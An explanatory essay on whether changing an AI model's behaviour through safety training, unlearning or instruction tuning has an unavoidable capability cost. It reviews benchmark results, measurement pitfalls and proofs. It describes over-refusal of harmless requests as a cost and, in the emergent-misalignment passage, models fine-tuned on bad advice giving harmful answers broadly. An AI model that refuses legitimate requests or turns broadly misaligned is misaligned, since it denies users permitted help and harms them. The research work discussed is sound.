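# What evidence could show that changing an AI model's behaviour has an irreducible capability cost

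## What would an irreducible capability cost be?

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from web pages, books and code. Developers then change its behaviour by training it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or lose some body of knowledge. Afterwards, the model often scores lower on tests unrelated to the change. The capability cost is the loss in abilities the developers meant to keep. An irreducible capability cost would be the part of that loss that no better technique could remove.

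The capability losses can be large. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with s1.1-7B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of examples) with R1-ACT, a published collection of worked safety judgements. Its average rate of safe responses on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to 98.4%, but its average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 21.1%. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 81.4% to 20.0%.

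Xie and colleagues also had the model restate the training examples in its own words before they trained it on them. Safety was again 98.4%, but reasoning was 42.3%. Rewording the data recovered 21 of the 37 points of reasoning lost without this step, so safety training did not have to cause the full loss. The experiment doesn't show whether another change would recover the remaining 15 or so.

### The origin of the "alignment tax"

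The capability cost of safety or preference training is usually called the alignment tax. The idea began as a worry about time and competition. In a 2017 entry, *aligning adds time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to consider the proposition that a responsible project building advanced AI would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that cut every corner. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *alignment tax* credits a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano with the distinction between paying the tax (persuading or coordinating developers to bear it) and reducing it through better algorithms. In the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, Markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. With no tax, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and with the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance.

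Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave Anthropic's language models a long prompt containing 14 example conversations to make them helpful, honest and harmless, then checked how the prompt affected other scores, including programming. It lowered small models' scores but barely changed those of large models.

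A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Paid labellers wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. A second model was trained to predict those rankings, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO then trained GPT-3 to produce outputs with high predicted rankings. People much preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, but the largest model did worse than before on several public tests. With a few worked examples in the prompt, its scores fell from 69.75 to 51.95 on SQuADv2 and from 35.27 to 27.78 on DROP, both reading tests, and from 39.93 to 26.58 on French-to-English translation.

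Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and then removed most of it. They mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, which left the labellers' preferences about where they were. SQuADv2 returned to 69.93, slightly above the original. DROP came back to 33.34 and translation to 36.76, so a loss of two or three points stayed on each. (Without worked examples in the prompt, DROP still stood 12 points below GPT-3, an early hint of how far a measured cost depends on the way of measuring.)

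"Tax" has since taken on several meanings. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates lost performance from the effort of developing an aligned model and from the delay before its release. Capability cost here means lost performance, whether measured in benchmark points, in loss (a model's error at predicting text) or in the extra training compute needed to make up for it.

### Cost, frontier and floor

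A capability cost means little without a stated behaviour target. The target is the desired change, with a specified test and strength, such as a 98% safe-response rate on three named tests or a given loss on biology text. Xie and colleagues trained six versions of s1.1-7B, using three safety datasets in original and reworded form. Their results give a different capability cost for each level of safety required.

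| Safety average required | Best reasoning average among the six | Training data behind it | Cost, from 57.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 48.7 | DirectRefusal, reworded | 9.1 |
| 98% | 44.1 | STAR-1, reworded | 13.7 |
| 98.4% | 42.3 | R1-ACT, reworded | 15.5 |
| 99% | 18.5 | DirectRefusal, original | 39.3 |

These four pairs of scores form a frontier, meaning the best combinations of behaviour change and retained capability reached so far, in this case within a single study. The choice of safety test affects the capability cost as much as the strength of the change required. On BeaverTails, a further safety test, the model behind the 98.4% row still produced harmful content for 39.9% of prompts. If the target also requires a rate below 5% on that test, this model no longer qualifies, and the capability cost for the 98.4% row rises from 15.5 points to 39.3. That increase depends on which six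 models happened to be trained, so it isn't evidence about language models in general.

Published definitions of the cost often leave out the safety level that training is meant to reach. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the score after training from the score before, and counts an improvement as a negative tax. Neither formula includes how safe the model became. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) does include a safety level, defining the capability cost as what a model loses when training brings it to a fixed level of safety.

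The starting point must be chosen with the same care. The *SAVeR²* method trains a model on mathematics and code in the same run as safety. The extra mathematics could raise the reasoning score by more than the safety training lowers it, and the formula would then give a tax of zero even though the safety training had reduced reasoning ability. For a single training step, the paper uses a stricter baseline, which is the step the model would have taken with the reasoning data alone. This baseline is better for any claim about unavoidable cost, because such a claim depends on how good the model could have been with the same resources and no change in behaviour.

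The floor is the lowest cost that any method within a stated scope could reach. Write *t* for the behaviour target, *S* for the scope (the set of methods allowed), *b(m)* for the strength of the behaviour that method *m* produces, *c(m)* for the capability it leaves, and *c₀* for the capability of the comparison model. Then

floor(*t*, *S*) = the minimum of *c₀* − *c(m)*, over all *m* in *S* with *b(m)* ≥ *t*.

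The floor is the lowest capability cost that any method could achieve, including methods nobody has thought of yet. The observed frontier includes only what people have already achieved, so it gives an upper bound on the floor but no lower bound.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

Suppose a base model scores 80 on the abilities to be kept. Method A reaches the behaviour target and lowers the score to 74. Method B reaches the same target and lowers it to 77. Another team trains a new model from scratch to meet the target, using 6% more compute than the base model took, and it scores 79. The losses are 6, 3 and 1 points, so the irreducible cost is at most 1 point for a team that can retrain with 6% more compute. It may be lower for a team that can use 10% more. For a team that must work with the existing model, it is still at most 3 points.

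Now suppose that twenty further methods reach the target and none leaves a score above 77. Neither bound on the floor changes. The floor could still be zero, or even negative, since training for a behaviour sometimes improves other scores. (InstructGPT with pretraining data mixed in beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings.) One example is enough to show that the floor is at most 3, but "at least 3" is a claim about every method in the scope, so a list of failures can establish it only if the list includes all of them.

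The InstructGPT work contains a small example of this. A simpler remedy than mixing in pretraining data is to strengthen the penalty for drifting away from the original model (the KL penalty). Ouyang and colleagues tested this on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at 100 times the default penalty, which made the model markedly worse at what it was being trained to do, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP had not fully recovered. A laboratory that knew only this remedy could have seen the loss persist at every setting and called it intrinsic. But giving enough weight to pretraining data recovered both scores on the same model.

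Failed attempts to lower the cost still provide some evidence. If many methods that work in different ways all stop at the same cost, a much lower minimum becomes less plausible, though how much less depends on how different the methods are. Only a lower bound, a proof that no method in scope can do better than a given cost, raises the known minimum. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the literature on the tax as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, not as grounds for assuming that usefulness must fall. This is a fair reading, because the results so far are almost entirely upper bounds.

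### Four scopes, four meanings of "intrinsic"

Researchers who call a trade-off intrinsic or fundamental seldom say what they are holding fixed. Sun, Liu and colleagues write that "a fundamental trade-off exists between safety alignment and general reasoning capability", but they also present a method that, by their account, makes models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters safer without compromising general reasoning. If they are right about the method, the trade-off was fundamental only to earlier methods. A claim that a cost is irreducible therefore needs a scope, and four scopes are worth distinguishing.

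A capability cost can be intrinsic to a class of methods, meaning that it is built into a technique. The sweep on the small model comes close to demonstrating a minimum cost across all settings of the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training, because it ran up to values that spoiled the training. Such a result is useful to an engineer, who can respond by switching techniques. Canale treats the measured burden of aligning a model as a property of the risk, method and evaluation taken together, and one that better methods can change.

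For **a given trained model**, a cost is intrinsic if it comes from how that model stores what it has learned. Claiming such a cost requires a limit on how much the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can be edited. The limit might be a number of training steps, a share of the weights, or a distance from their original values. Without one, someone could change every weight by any amount and so replace the model with a different one, and the minimum cost would be the same as for retraining.

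In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) sets a cap, *B*, on how far training may shift a model's internal representations. Young assumes that safety and each ability correspond to directions in the space of those representations, and defines τ as the share of the safety direction (strictly, its squared projection) that lies within the space the abilities span. The largest safety gain that leaves every ability unchanged is then *B*√(1 − τ). If τ is 0.36 and *B* is 1, that gain is 0.8, so a gain of 0.9 is impossible without changing some ability. If *B* rises to 1.125, a gain of 0.9 becomes possible with every ability unchanged. The capability cost at the lower cap is real, but it depends on the cap as well as the model. A larger cap fails to help only when τ equals 1. Whether real models satisfy these assumptions is covered in the discussion of proofs.

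A capability cost could be irreducible for a given **training budget**, meaning a fixed amount of compute, data and model size. Any training method within those limits is allowed, including starting from scratch. The cost is intrinsic in the sense that resources used for the behaviour are no longer available for other abilities. It should be measured against the best model the same budget could produce with no behaviour target. A developer with a larger budget may be able to recover the lost capability, so the loss can be expressed as the extra resources needed. Leike proposes a similar conversion for compute at the time of use. If the aligned model needs two attempts at every task, with the better one kept, to match the unaligned model's single attempt, the alignment tax is 100%.

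In the strongest sense, an irreducible cost is one that would remain with any system and any budget. Such a cost exists only if the task itself creates it, because the desired behaviour and the capability require incompatible things. A lay reader is likely to understand "irreducible" in this sense.

Widening the scope to allow more methods, while keeping the same comparison model, can lower the floor on capability loss but never raise it, because the earlier methods are still allowed. A floor proved for one technique therefore does not establish a floor for the trained model under other techniques, and a floor for one trained model does not establish one for its successor. A floor set by the task itself would apply to all of these techniques and models.

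### Costs that follow from the definitions

Some irreducible costs follow from the task itself and can be proved without an experiment, but they are of little interest. A model that must not answer chemistry questions will score lower on chemistry. If one question in ten on a general science test is about chemistry, and the model used to get 80% of those right, refusing them all takes 8 points off the total. No method can avoid this loss, because the developers asked for the refusals that cause it. It makes sense to remove those questions from the test and check whether scores in physics or history fell as well.

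The line is harder to draw in practice than in the example. Leike counts refusals of legitimate requests as a performance tax, and cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safeguards made some legitimate uses harder. Whether such a loss follows from the definitions depends on the target. If the target was to refuse only harmful requests, refusing a harmless one damages an ability that was meant to be kept, and a better method might avoid it. But a student and a poisoner can type the same sentence, and a system given only that sentence cannot refuse the poisoner without also refusing the student.

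Researchers who want a model to lose knowledge use two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set contains what it should keep, such as the rest of biology and everyday prose. If the same facts appear in both sets, some of the measured capability cost results from how the sets were chosen. The cost worth investigating is whatever remains once the overlap is removed.

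The usual explanation for that remainder is entanglement, meaning that what developers want to change shares internal structure with what they want to keep. A model may process a paper on vaccines and a paper on weaponised viruses using much of the same structure, so that damage to one use also damages the other. The explanation matters most for post-hoc methods, which developers apply after pretraining, because these methods start from the internal structure that pretraining produced. They include fine-tuning, unlearning, editing chosen weights, and steering the model's internal activity while it runs.

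*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes a testable explanation for why safety training can weaken other skills. Each training step changes the weights in some direction, and if that direction overlaps with one that supports another skill, that skill changes too. Sun and colleagues estimate the directions behind general abilities from a small sample of ordinary data and subtract the overlap from every safety step. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, plain safety fine-tuning lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.33 to 57.30. With the subtraction, the score was 63.03. However, the score on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests, was 87.37 with the subtraction and 90.48 without it, so some of the recovery may reflect weaker safety behaviour. Sun and colleagues don't attribute the whole capability loss to this interference.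 They also mention the choice of data, the calibration of refusals and the optimiser settings, all of which a developer can adjust without changing the pretrained model.

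## How can a measured cost mislead?

A correctly measured capability cost is an upper bound on the irreducible cost. If a researcher overestimates the measured cost, the bound still holds but is too high, and people may mistake an avoidable loss for an unavoidable one. If the researcher underestimates it, the estimate can fall below the irreducible cost, making it look as though that cost can be reduced after all.

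### Weak training and unequal strength

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B separately on two sets of 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the same single sentence of reasoning comes before every refusal. In the other set, sampled from the existing SafeChain dataset, each refusal follows long reasoning about the particular question. They then gave each model 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and counted the harmful answers.

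| Model | Harmful answers (%) | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH500 | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 |

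Reasoning scores fell by 7 points after training on the SafeChain dataset and by 31 after training on DirectRefusal. Huang and colleagues concluded that "there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they trained on each dataset in only one way, using supervised fine-tuning at one learning rate for five passes through the data. They acknowledge that they did not use reinforcement learning and that their findings may not carry over to it.

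One result from Huang and colleagues shows how much a poor training recipe can add to the measured cost. They also trained LIMO32B, another reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-instruct, with SafeChain. Its GPQA score fell from 49.49 to 41.41, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the model became no safer, a gain in safety can't explain the eight-point loss. On a third model, from DeepSeek, training with SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point and cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspected that the data suited this model because a related DeepSeek model had written it. In a later experiment by Xie and colleagues, a model kept more of its reasoning when it restated its training examples in its own words, which fits that suspicion.

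The table also can't show which dataset is more efficient, because the two didn't produce the same change in behaviour. DirectRefusal reduced reasoning performance four times as much as SafeChain, but it left a harmful-answer rate of 0.8%, compared with 30.8% for SafeChain. A fair comparison would train less on DirectRefusal, or more on SafeChain, until the rates matched. A developer who could accept harmful answers to 17% of these prompts could instead use the untouched Qwen-32B-instruct, which reasons better than the DirectRefusal model by 8 points.

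Later researchers have mostly looked for training methods that reduce capability less. Xie and colleagues list a study in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and capability. They also list a method called RPSA, which, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which Huang and colleagues had left out, and report that their method, SAVeR², preserves general ability. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers that a program can check.

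*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which predates both of these 2026 papers, concluded that a slight loss remained after mitigation. But it also defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, so its definition assumes what the evidence would have to show.

### Abilities a test fails to bring out

A model can lose points on a test by giving the right answer in the wrong format. If the scoring program accepts only the letter B and the model writes a sentence about the second option, the score falls even though the model can still answer the question correctly.

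Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, encountered this problem while comparing 120 pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an aligned version from the same provider. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt partway through a structured answer and measured the probability that the model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject" as the next word. With a plainer ending, the base models' total probability on those words dropped from about 90% to below 10%, too little for a usable prediction.

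Here the format problem affected the base models, and Shapira and colleagues excluded any pair in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words. If the same problem affected an aligned model and nobody checked, the model's lower score would be mistaken for a capability cost. The format problem may partly explain why InstructGPT lost so much more on DROP without worked examples in the prompt, since worked examples show a model what an answer should look like.

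In the strategic-prediction study, base models' predictions correlated better with people's actual choices than aligned models' did in 213 of 235 comparisons. Prompt format does not explain this result, because base models still did better about five times as often as aligned models when both received the same plain text or both received the aligned model's chat format. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

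The aligned models might still have the ability without showing it by default. Elicitation means trying to bring out such an ability, by prompting or by further training. Shapira and colleagues tried prompting, telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to answer as an outside observer, a selfish player or an emotional one. Across ten wordings in bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. With the direct instruction to predict a human, base models won 105 comparisons and lost 3.

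So prompting did not recover the ability. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless argue that the knowledge survives, because aligned models did better on some other prediction tasks, and general damage would have made them worse on all of them. This is a good argument against general damage, but it doesn't show that the models retain knowledge of how people bluff or retaliate. A stronger test would fine-tune both models of a pair on the same few hundred human decisions and compare them on new games. If the gap closed, most of the measured cost would be suppression. Both models need the extra training, because an aligned model trained alone might be learning the skill from scratch. The aligned model would also have to meet its behaviour target afterwards, or the fine-tuning might have undone the alignment.

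### Damage that no test measured

The same study shows how a narrow set of tests can hide a cost. Aligned models predicted human choices better in 57 of 71 pairs on games that people played only once, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. A team that ran only these tests would have reported that alignment improves the prediction of human behaviour. Even in the bargaining games, aligned models predicted better in the first round, by 61 to 32. They predicted worse from the second round on, by 82 to 4, once the players had a history with each other.

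Saturated tests, on which most models answer nearly every question correctly, also hide losses because they have few hard questions left that a weaker model would miss. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The SafeChain results for s1.1-32B give a mild example. The model's score fell by 4.2 points on MATH500, where it started at 91.6, compared with 7.1 on GPQA and 10 on AIME24. Yet its share of wrong answers on MATH500 grew by half, from 8.4% to 12.6%, while on each of the harder tests it grew by about a sixth.

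Changing a model's behaviour can also damage qualities that accuracy tests don't measure. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) studied one of these, calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives each of a set of answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. The paper used expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect.

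Hu and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. Accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +3.0 points across the seven models, but calibration error was at most 0.07 in every base model and at least 0.33 in every tuned one. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell only slightly, from 43.6% to 43.1%, while calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.45. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with no matching gain in accuracy.

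This newly found cost may itself overstate what is unavoidable. Temperature scaling, a standard repair, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This can reduce overconfidence without changing the model's top answer. Hu and colleagues object that the method needs labelled examples for each task and can't improve accuracy or the variety of a model's writing. These are fair practical objections, but any calibration error that one constant can remove is reducible.

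### Better than both parents, at a weaker target

Hu and colleagues' own remedy was to blend each model's weights from before and after instruction tuning. In its simplest form, the blend is

*θ*(λ) = (1 − λ) *θ*(base) + λ *θ*(tuned),

where *θ* stands for the weights and λ runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the tuned one. Their main results use a version that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. It requires no further training.

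For Gemma-3 12B, the blend at λ = 0.4 scored 44.25 on MMLU-Pro, above both the base model (42.35) and the tuned model (39.82). Its calibration error was 0.219, against 0.024 for the base model and 0.533 for the tuned one, so blending recovered about 60% of the lost calibration. For Llama-3.1-8B, a blend at λ = 0.7 scored 33.0 on GPQA, while the two models it combined scored 31.5 and 29.1. Three blending methods gave similar patterns.

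These results show that a loss in an officially released model can be avoidable, at least for a weaker change in behaviour. The blend at λ = 0.4 lacked much of the behaviour that instruction tuning was meant to produce. It scored 40.67 on the instruction-following test IFEval, against 77.08 for the tuned model. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing where higher is safer, it scored 43.3, almost the same as the base model's 43.2 and half the tuned model's 86.4. The loss on MMLU-Pro therefore depends on which of these behaviours the model is required to have.

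| Behaviour required of Gemma-3 12B | Best qualifying version | MMLU-Pro | Cost, from 42.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval of at least 40 | λ = 0.4 | 44.25 | −1.90 |
| IFEval of at least 75 | λ = 0.9 | 41.43 | 0.92 |
| IFEval of at least 75 and ToxiGen of at least 80 | tuned model, unblended | 39.82 | 2.53 |

Blending still removed almost two thirds of the capability loss at nearly full instruction-following. If the target also includes low toxicity, none of the arc blends meets it, and the capability loss is again that of the tuned model.

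### A trade-off made by the choice of tests

Sometimes the test for the behaviour and the test for the ability measure nearly the same thing. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied how fine-tuning on bad advice in one field makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf identified eight directions in which the weights of three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had changed together after other researchers fine-tuned them on bad advice. Nadaf then trained the original model on reckless financial advice while preventing any change along those directions.

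Nadaf scored the results with a margin, the log-probability of a bad answer minus that of a better answer of similar length. A lower margin means the model leans less towards the bad answer. One set of 195 prompts tested for broad misalignment on questions unrelated to the training. Another 120 prompts asked for villain dialogue, explanations of malware and critiques of code, to test whether the model could still write as a capable bad character.

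| Training | Misalignment margin | In-character margin |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | −34.61 | 9.31 |
| Eight shared directions blocked | −35.15 | 3.50 |
| Eight random directions blocked | −34.76 | 9.56 |

Nadaf warns against reading this result as a small gain in alignment for a large loss of capability. Both tests count text by a bad author as the positive side, so anything that makes the model less likely to write such text necessarily lowers both margins. Nadaf writes that calling one drop a gain and the other a loss is "a labelling of two prompt sets". A weaker restriction might have shown whether the two margins could change separately. Nadaf planned one that removed four fifths of the movement along the eight directions, but did not run it.

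A more forceful intervention in the same study has a similar problem. Nadaf removed a related set of directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and the model's adherence to the bad advice it was taught fell from 0.902 to zero. But Nadaf measured adherence on the same alignment scale as misalignment, and a model that becomes careful everywhere necessarily stops giving reckless advice. Nadaf ran no general capability tests on this model, so these results don't show whether it got worse at mathematics or anything else.

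Some developers may want a model that can write convincing villains, so losing that ability would matter to them. But part of the loss may follow from how the desired behaviour is defined, just as a model that must refuse chemistry questions loses marks on a chemistry test. To find any further capability cost, researchers need tests that don't count the desired behaviour as a failure.

### What a cost figure needs

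Measured capability costs are evidence about an irreducible minimum only if the methods being compared achieve the target behaviour to the same degree. Researchers should run each method at several settings and compare costs where the behaviour scores match. They should also check that the change is more than superficial. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights after training to remove the persona directions, then added those directions back into its activity in increasing doses. The misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. An edit that only hides a behaviour may reduce capability very little, and counting it as a success would set the upper bound on the irreducible cost too low.

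Measuring the cost also requires **a broad retain suite**, a set of tests for the abilities the model should keep. It should cover skills both close to the target and far from it, include questions hard enough that a loss of ability would lower the score, and measure calibration as well as accuracy. Researchers should choose the tests before training and report each score separately. Instruction tuning raised Gemma-3 12B's score on hard mathematics problems by 39.5 points and lowered its MMLU-Pro score by 2.5, so averaging the two would show a large improvement and hide the loss.

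When a score falls, researchers should try to elicit the ability before concluding that it is lost. Adding worked examples to the prompt is an easy first step. A more demanding check is to give the changed model and the comparison model the same short round of fine-tuning.

Researchers then need to **repeat both the training and the tests**. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40% to 30% in the SafeChain experiment amounts to three questions, which account for nearly half of the 7-point drop in the reasoning average. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

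Finally, researchers should state in advance **a margin below which a cost counts as zero**, since no experiment can measure a loss of exactly zero. Nadaf did this for the model's adherence to its training, allowing a fall of 5 points. A small margin requires a large test. Suppose two models have almost equal scores, but on 20% of the questions one is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.2/*n*) for a test of *n* questions. With the 198 questions in the version of GPQA that Huang and colleagues used, it is 3.2 points. Narrowing the 95% interval to 1 point either side of the measured difference takes about 7,700 questions, before allowing for differences between training runs. Even then, if the margin is 1 point, a measured cost of 0.4 points with an interval from −0.6 to 1.4 would leave open whether the cost counts as zero.

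## Can a mathematical proof establish a floor?

A proof can establish a floor, but only where its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved lower bounds for learners with a fixed amount of data and for particular ways of editing a trained model. Nobody has proved one that covers every way of building a language model, and such a proof would have to show that the task itself contains a conflict.

### The existence argument

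Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse questions about making nerve agents and to answer everything else as before. Let *f*(*x*) be the original model's answer to an input *x*, and let *r*(*x*) be a test that equals 1 if *x* is a question about making nerve agents and 0 otherwise. A system that refuses when *r*(*x*) = 1 and returns *f*(*x*) when *r*(*x*) = 0 meets the behaviour target. Its capability cost is zero because it gives the original answer to every other question.

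The argument doesn't depend on this example. A language model reads a limited length of text in a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible inputs is finite, though enormous. A large enough system could implement any assignment of answers to those inputs, if only by storing a giant table. If at least one assignment has both the new behaviour and all the old abilities, the floor for the task alone is zero or below. A floor above zero would require the behaviour and the ability to demand different answers to the same input. (Some theorems about classifiers that must resist slightly altered images claim a conflict of this kind, for artificial data.)

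A model can still lose capability in practice. The combined system contains the original model and the test, so it is larger than the original. A team that must keep the model at its old size has to fit the test into the existing weights, and the model may lose some ability as a result. That loss would be a floor for a given model size.

Some targets, such as a more polite tone, change every answer, so there are no unaffected inputs. The argument then needs a different construction, in which a second component rewrites the original model's answers without changing their content. This takes extra computation but doesn't create a conflict between tone and knowledge.

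The test also has to identify the affected inputs, and errors in either direction make the system worse. If the original model answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly and the test wrongly flags 2% of them, accuracy on ordinary questions falls by about 1.6 percentage points. If the test misses 5% of the forbidden questions, the original model answers those, and the behaviour falls short of its target. A better test reduces both kinds of error, but only as far as the text of a request allows forbidden questions to be distinguished from ordinary ones.

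That limit is a true floor. Let *D* be the total variation distance between harmful and harmless requests, which is 0 if both groups of people send the same texts equally often and 1 if they never send the same text. Any test's false-alarm rate and miss rate must add up to at least 1 − *D*. If *D* is 0.9 and the developer tolerates misses on 2% of harmful requests, the system must refuse at least 8% of harmless ones. If the model has 80% accuracy on typical requests, those refusals lower its accuracy by about 6.4 percentage points, whatever its size. Only further information, such as proof of who is asking, would reduce this loss, because the student and the poisoner can type the same sentence.

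The argument has a clear gap because it covers only behaviour targets that concern a system's answers, and some targets concern what the weights contain. A developer who publishes a model's weights may want to remove its knowledge of nerve agents so that nobody can restore it with a little training. The combined system fails this target because it contains the original model, with that knowledge intact, and anyone with the weights can remove the test. Another system might still meet the target without losing other capabilities, but this construction doesn't provide one.

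Finally, the argument proves that a system exists without giving a way to find it. If the task contains no conflict, a floor could still come from the developer's limited number of examples, labels and training steps.

### A floor set by the amount of data

Language models sometimes reproduce phone numbers and addresses from their training text, and a developer might want a model that stores no such details. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved that for some tasks, any learning algorithm that produces an accurate model must memorise nearly the whole content of training examples, including parts irrelevant to the task. By their account, this extends a result from a year earlier by Vitaly Feldman, who showed that some problems require a learner to memorise the labels of individual examples.

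One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next word. A population has many groups, each with its own string of *d* random bits. Each training example names a group and gives the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and with errors in some bits. At test time, the model is given a new example of the beginning of one group's string and must predict the next bit. In their other task, each group has fixed values for a small share of the *d* bits, the rest are random, and the model must identify which group a new item belongs to.

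If the training set has as many examples as there are groups, and all groups are equally common, about 37% of the examples are each the only one from their group. The learner can't determine which bits of such an example are mistakes or which ones a later question will depend on, so it has to keep them all to stay accurate.

Brown and colleagues express this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let *X* be a training set of *n* examples with *d* bits each, *M* the trained model, and *P* a full description of the population. If a learner's error is within a small constant of the best possible, then

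*I*(*X*; *M* | *P*) ≥ constant × *nd*.

Conditioning on *P* removes whatever the model has learned about the population as a whole. The remaining information is about this particular training set, including its mistakes.

The proof turns learning into a two-player game. Alice sees the training examples and sends Bob a single message. Bob sees a test question and must answer it from that message. A trained model can serve as the message, so if every message that lets Bob answer accurately must contain many bits, so must every accurate model. The proof holds for all learners because it doesn't depend on neural networks or any particular training procedure.

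For a single group and no flipped bits, Brown and colleagues give a formula. A learner whose accuracy is within ε of the best possible, for small ε, must satisfy

*I*(*X*; *M*) ≥ ((*d* + 1)/2) × (1 − *h*(2ε)),

where *h*(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability *p*. Take a string of 1,000 bits. Alice's example is long enough to settle Bob's question about half the time, and otherwise he has to guess, so the best possible accuracy is about 75%. To come within one point of it, a model needs at least 430 bits about the example. A developer who allowed it only 400 would have to accept less than 74%. At ε = 0.25 the formula gives zero, as it should, since a model that stores nothing can still guess and be right half the time.

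This is a real floor, with a behaviour target (store at most 400 bits), a capability cost (more than one point) and a scope that includes every algorithm. But it holds only under particular data conditions. If the learner knew the population in advance, it could ignore the training set and write down the best predictor. With many more examples than groups, no group would have only one example, and for some of the tasks a far smaller model would then be accurate enough. So a good model that retains little of its training set does exist, as the existence argument requires, but a learner with too few examples cannot identify it.

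The proof also assumes a constructed population whose groups are independent of one another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language or images, where knowledge of one subject often helps with another. They believe, but haven't proved, that weaker versions of the result would hold without this assumption, provided that examples mix useful with useless detail and the learner can't separate them.

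Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how the floor changes as data grows. They start from the rule that processing can't create information. A model learns about future test items only through its training set, so it can't contain more information about them than the training set does. Under a strong data processing inequality, the model's information about a new item is at most a fraction ρ of its information about the training set. If ρ is one thousandth and an accurate prediction requires 0.1 bits about the new item, the model must hold at least 100 bits about its training set. Feldman and colleagues use a similar inequality to subtract the part of this information that describes the population.

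In their main example, ordinary items scatter around zero in *d* dimensions, and the members of a cluster scatter around another, unknown point. The learner sees *n* members of the cluster and must then tell new members from ordinary items. Feldman and colleagues set the distance between the two centres so that one example is just enough to do this, which gives two members of the cluster a correlation of about 1/√*d* in each dimension. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) data, the fraction ρ is the square of the correlation, or about 1/*d*, so a learner with one example must store on the order of *d* bits. With *n* examples, the requirement falls to the order of *d*/*n*. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 bits for one example and 100 bits for a hundred.

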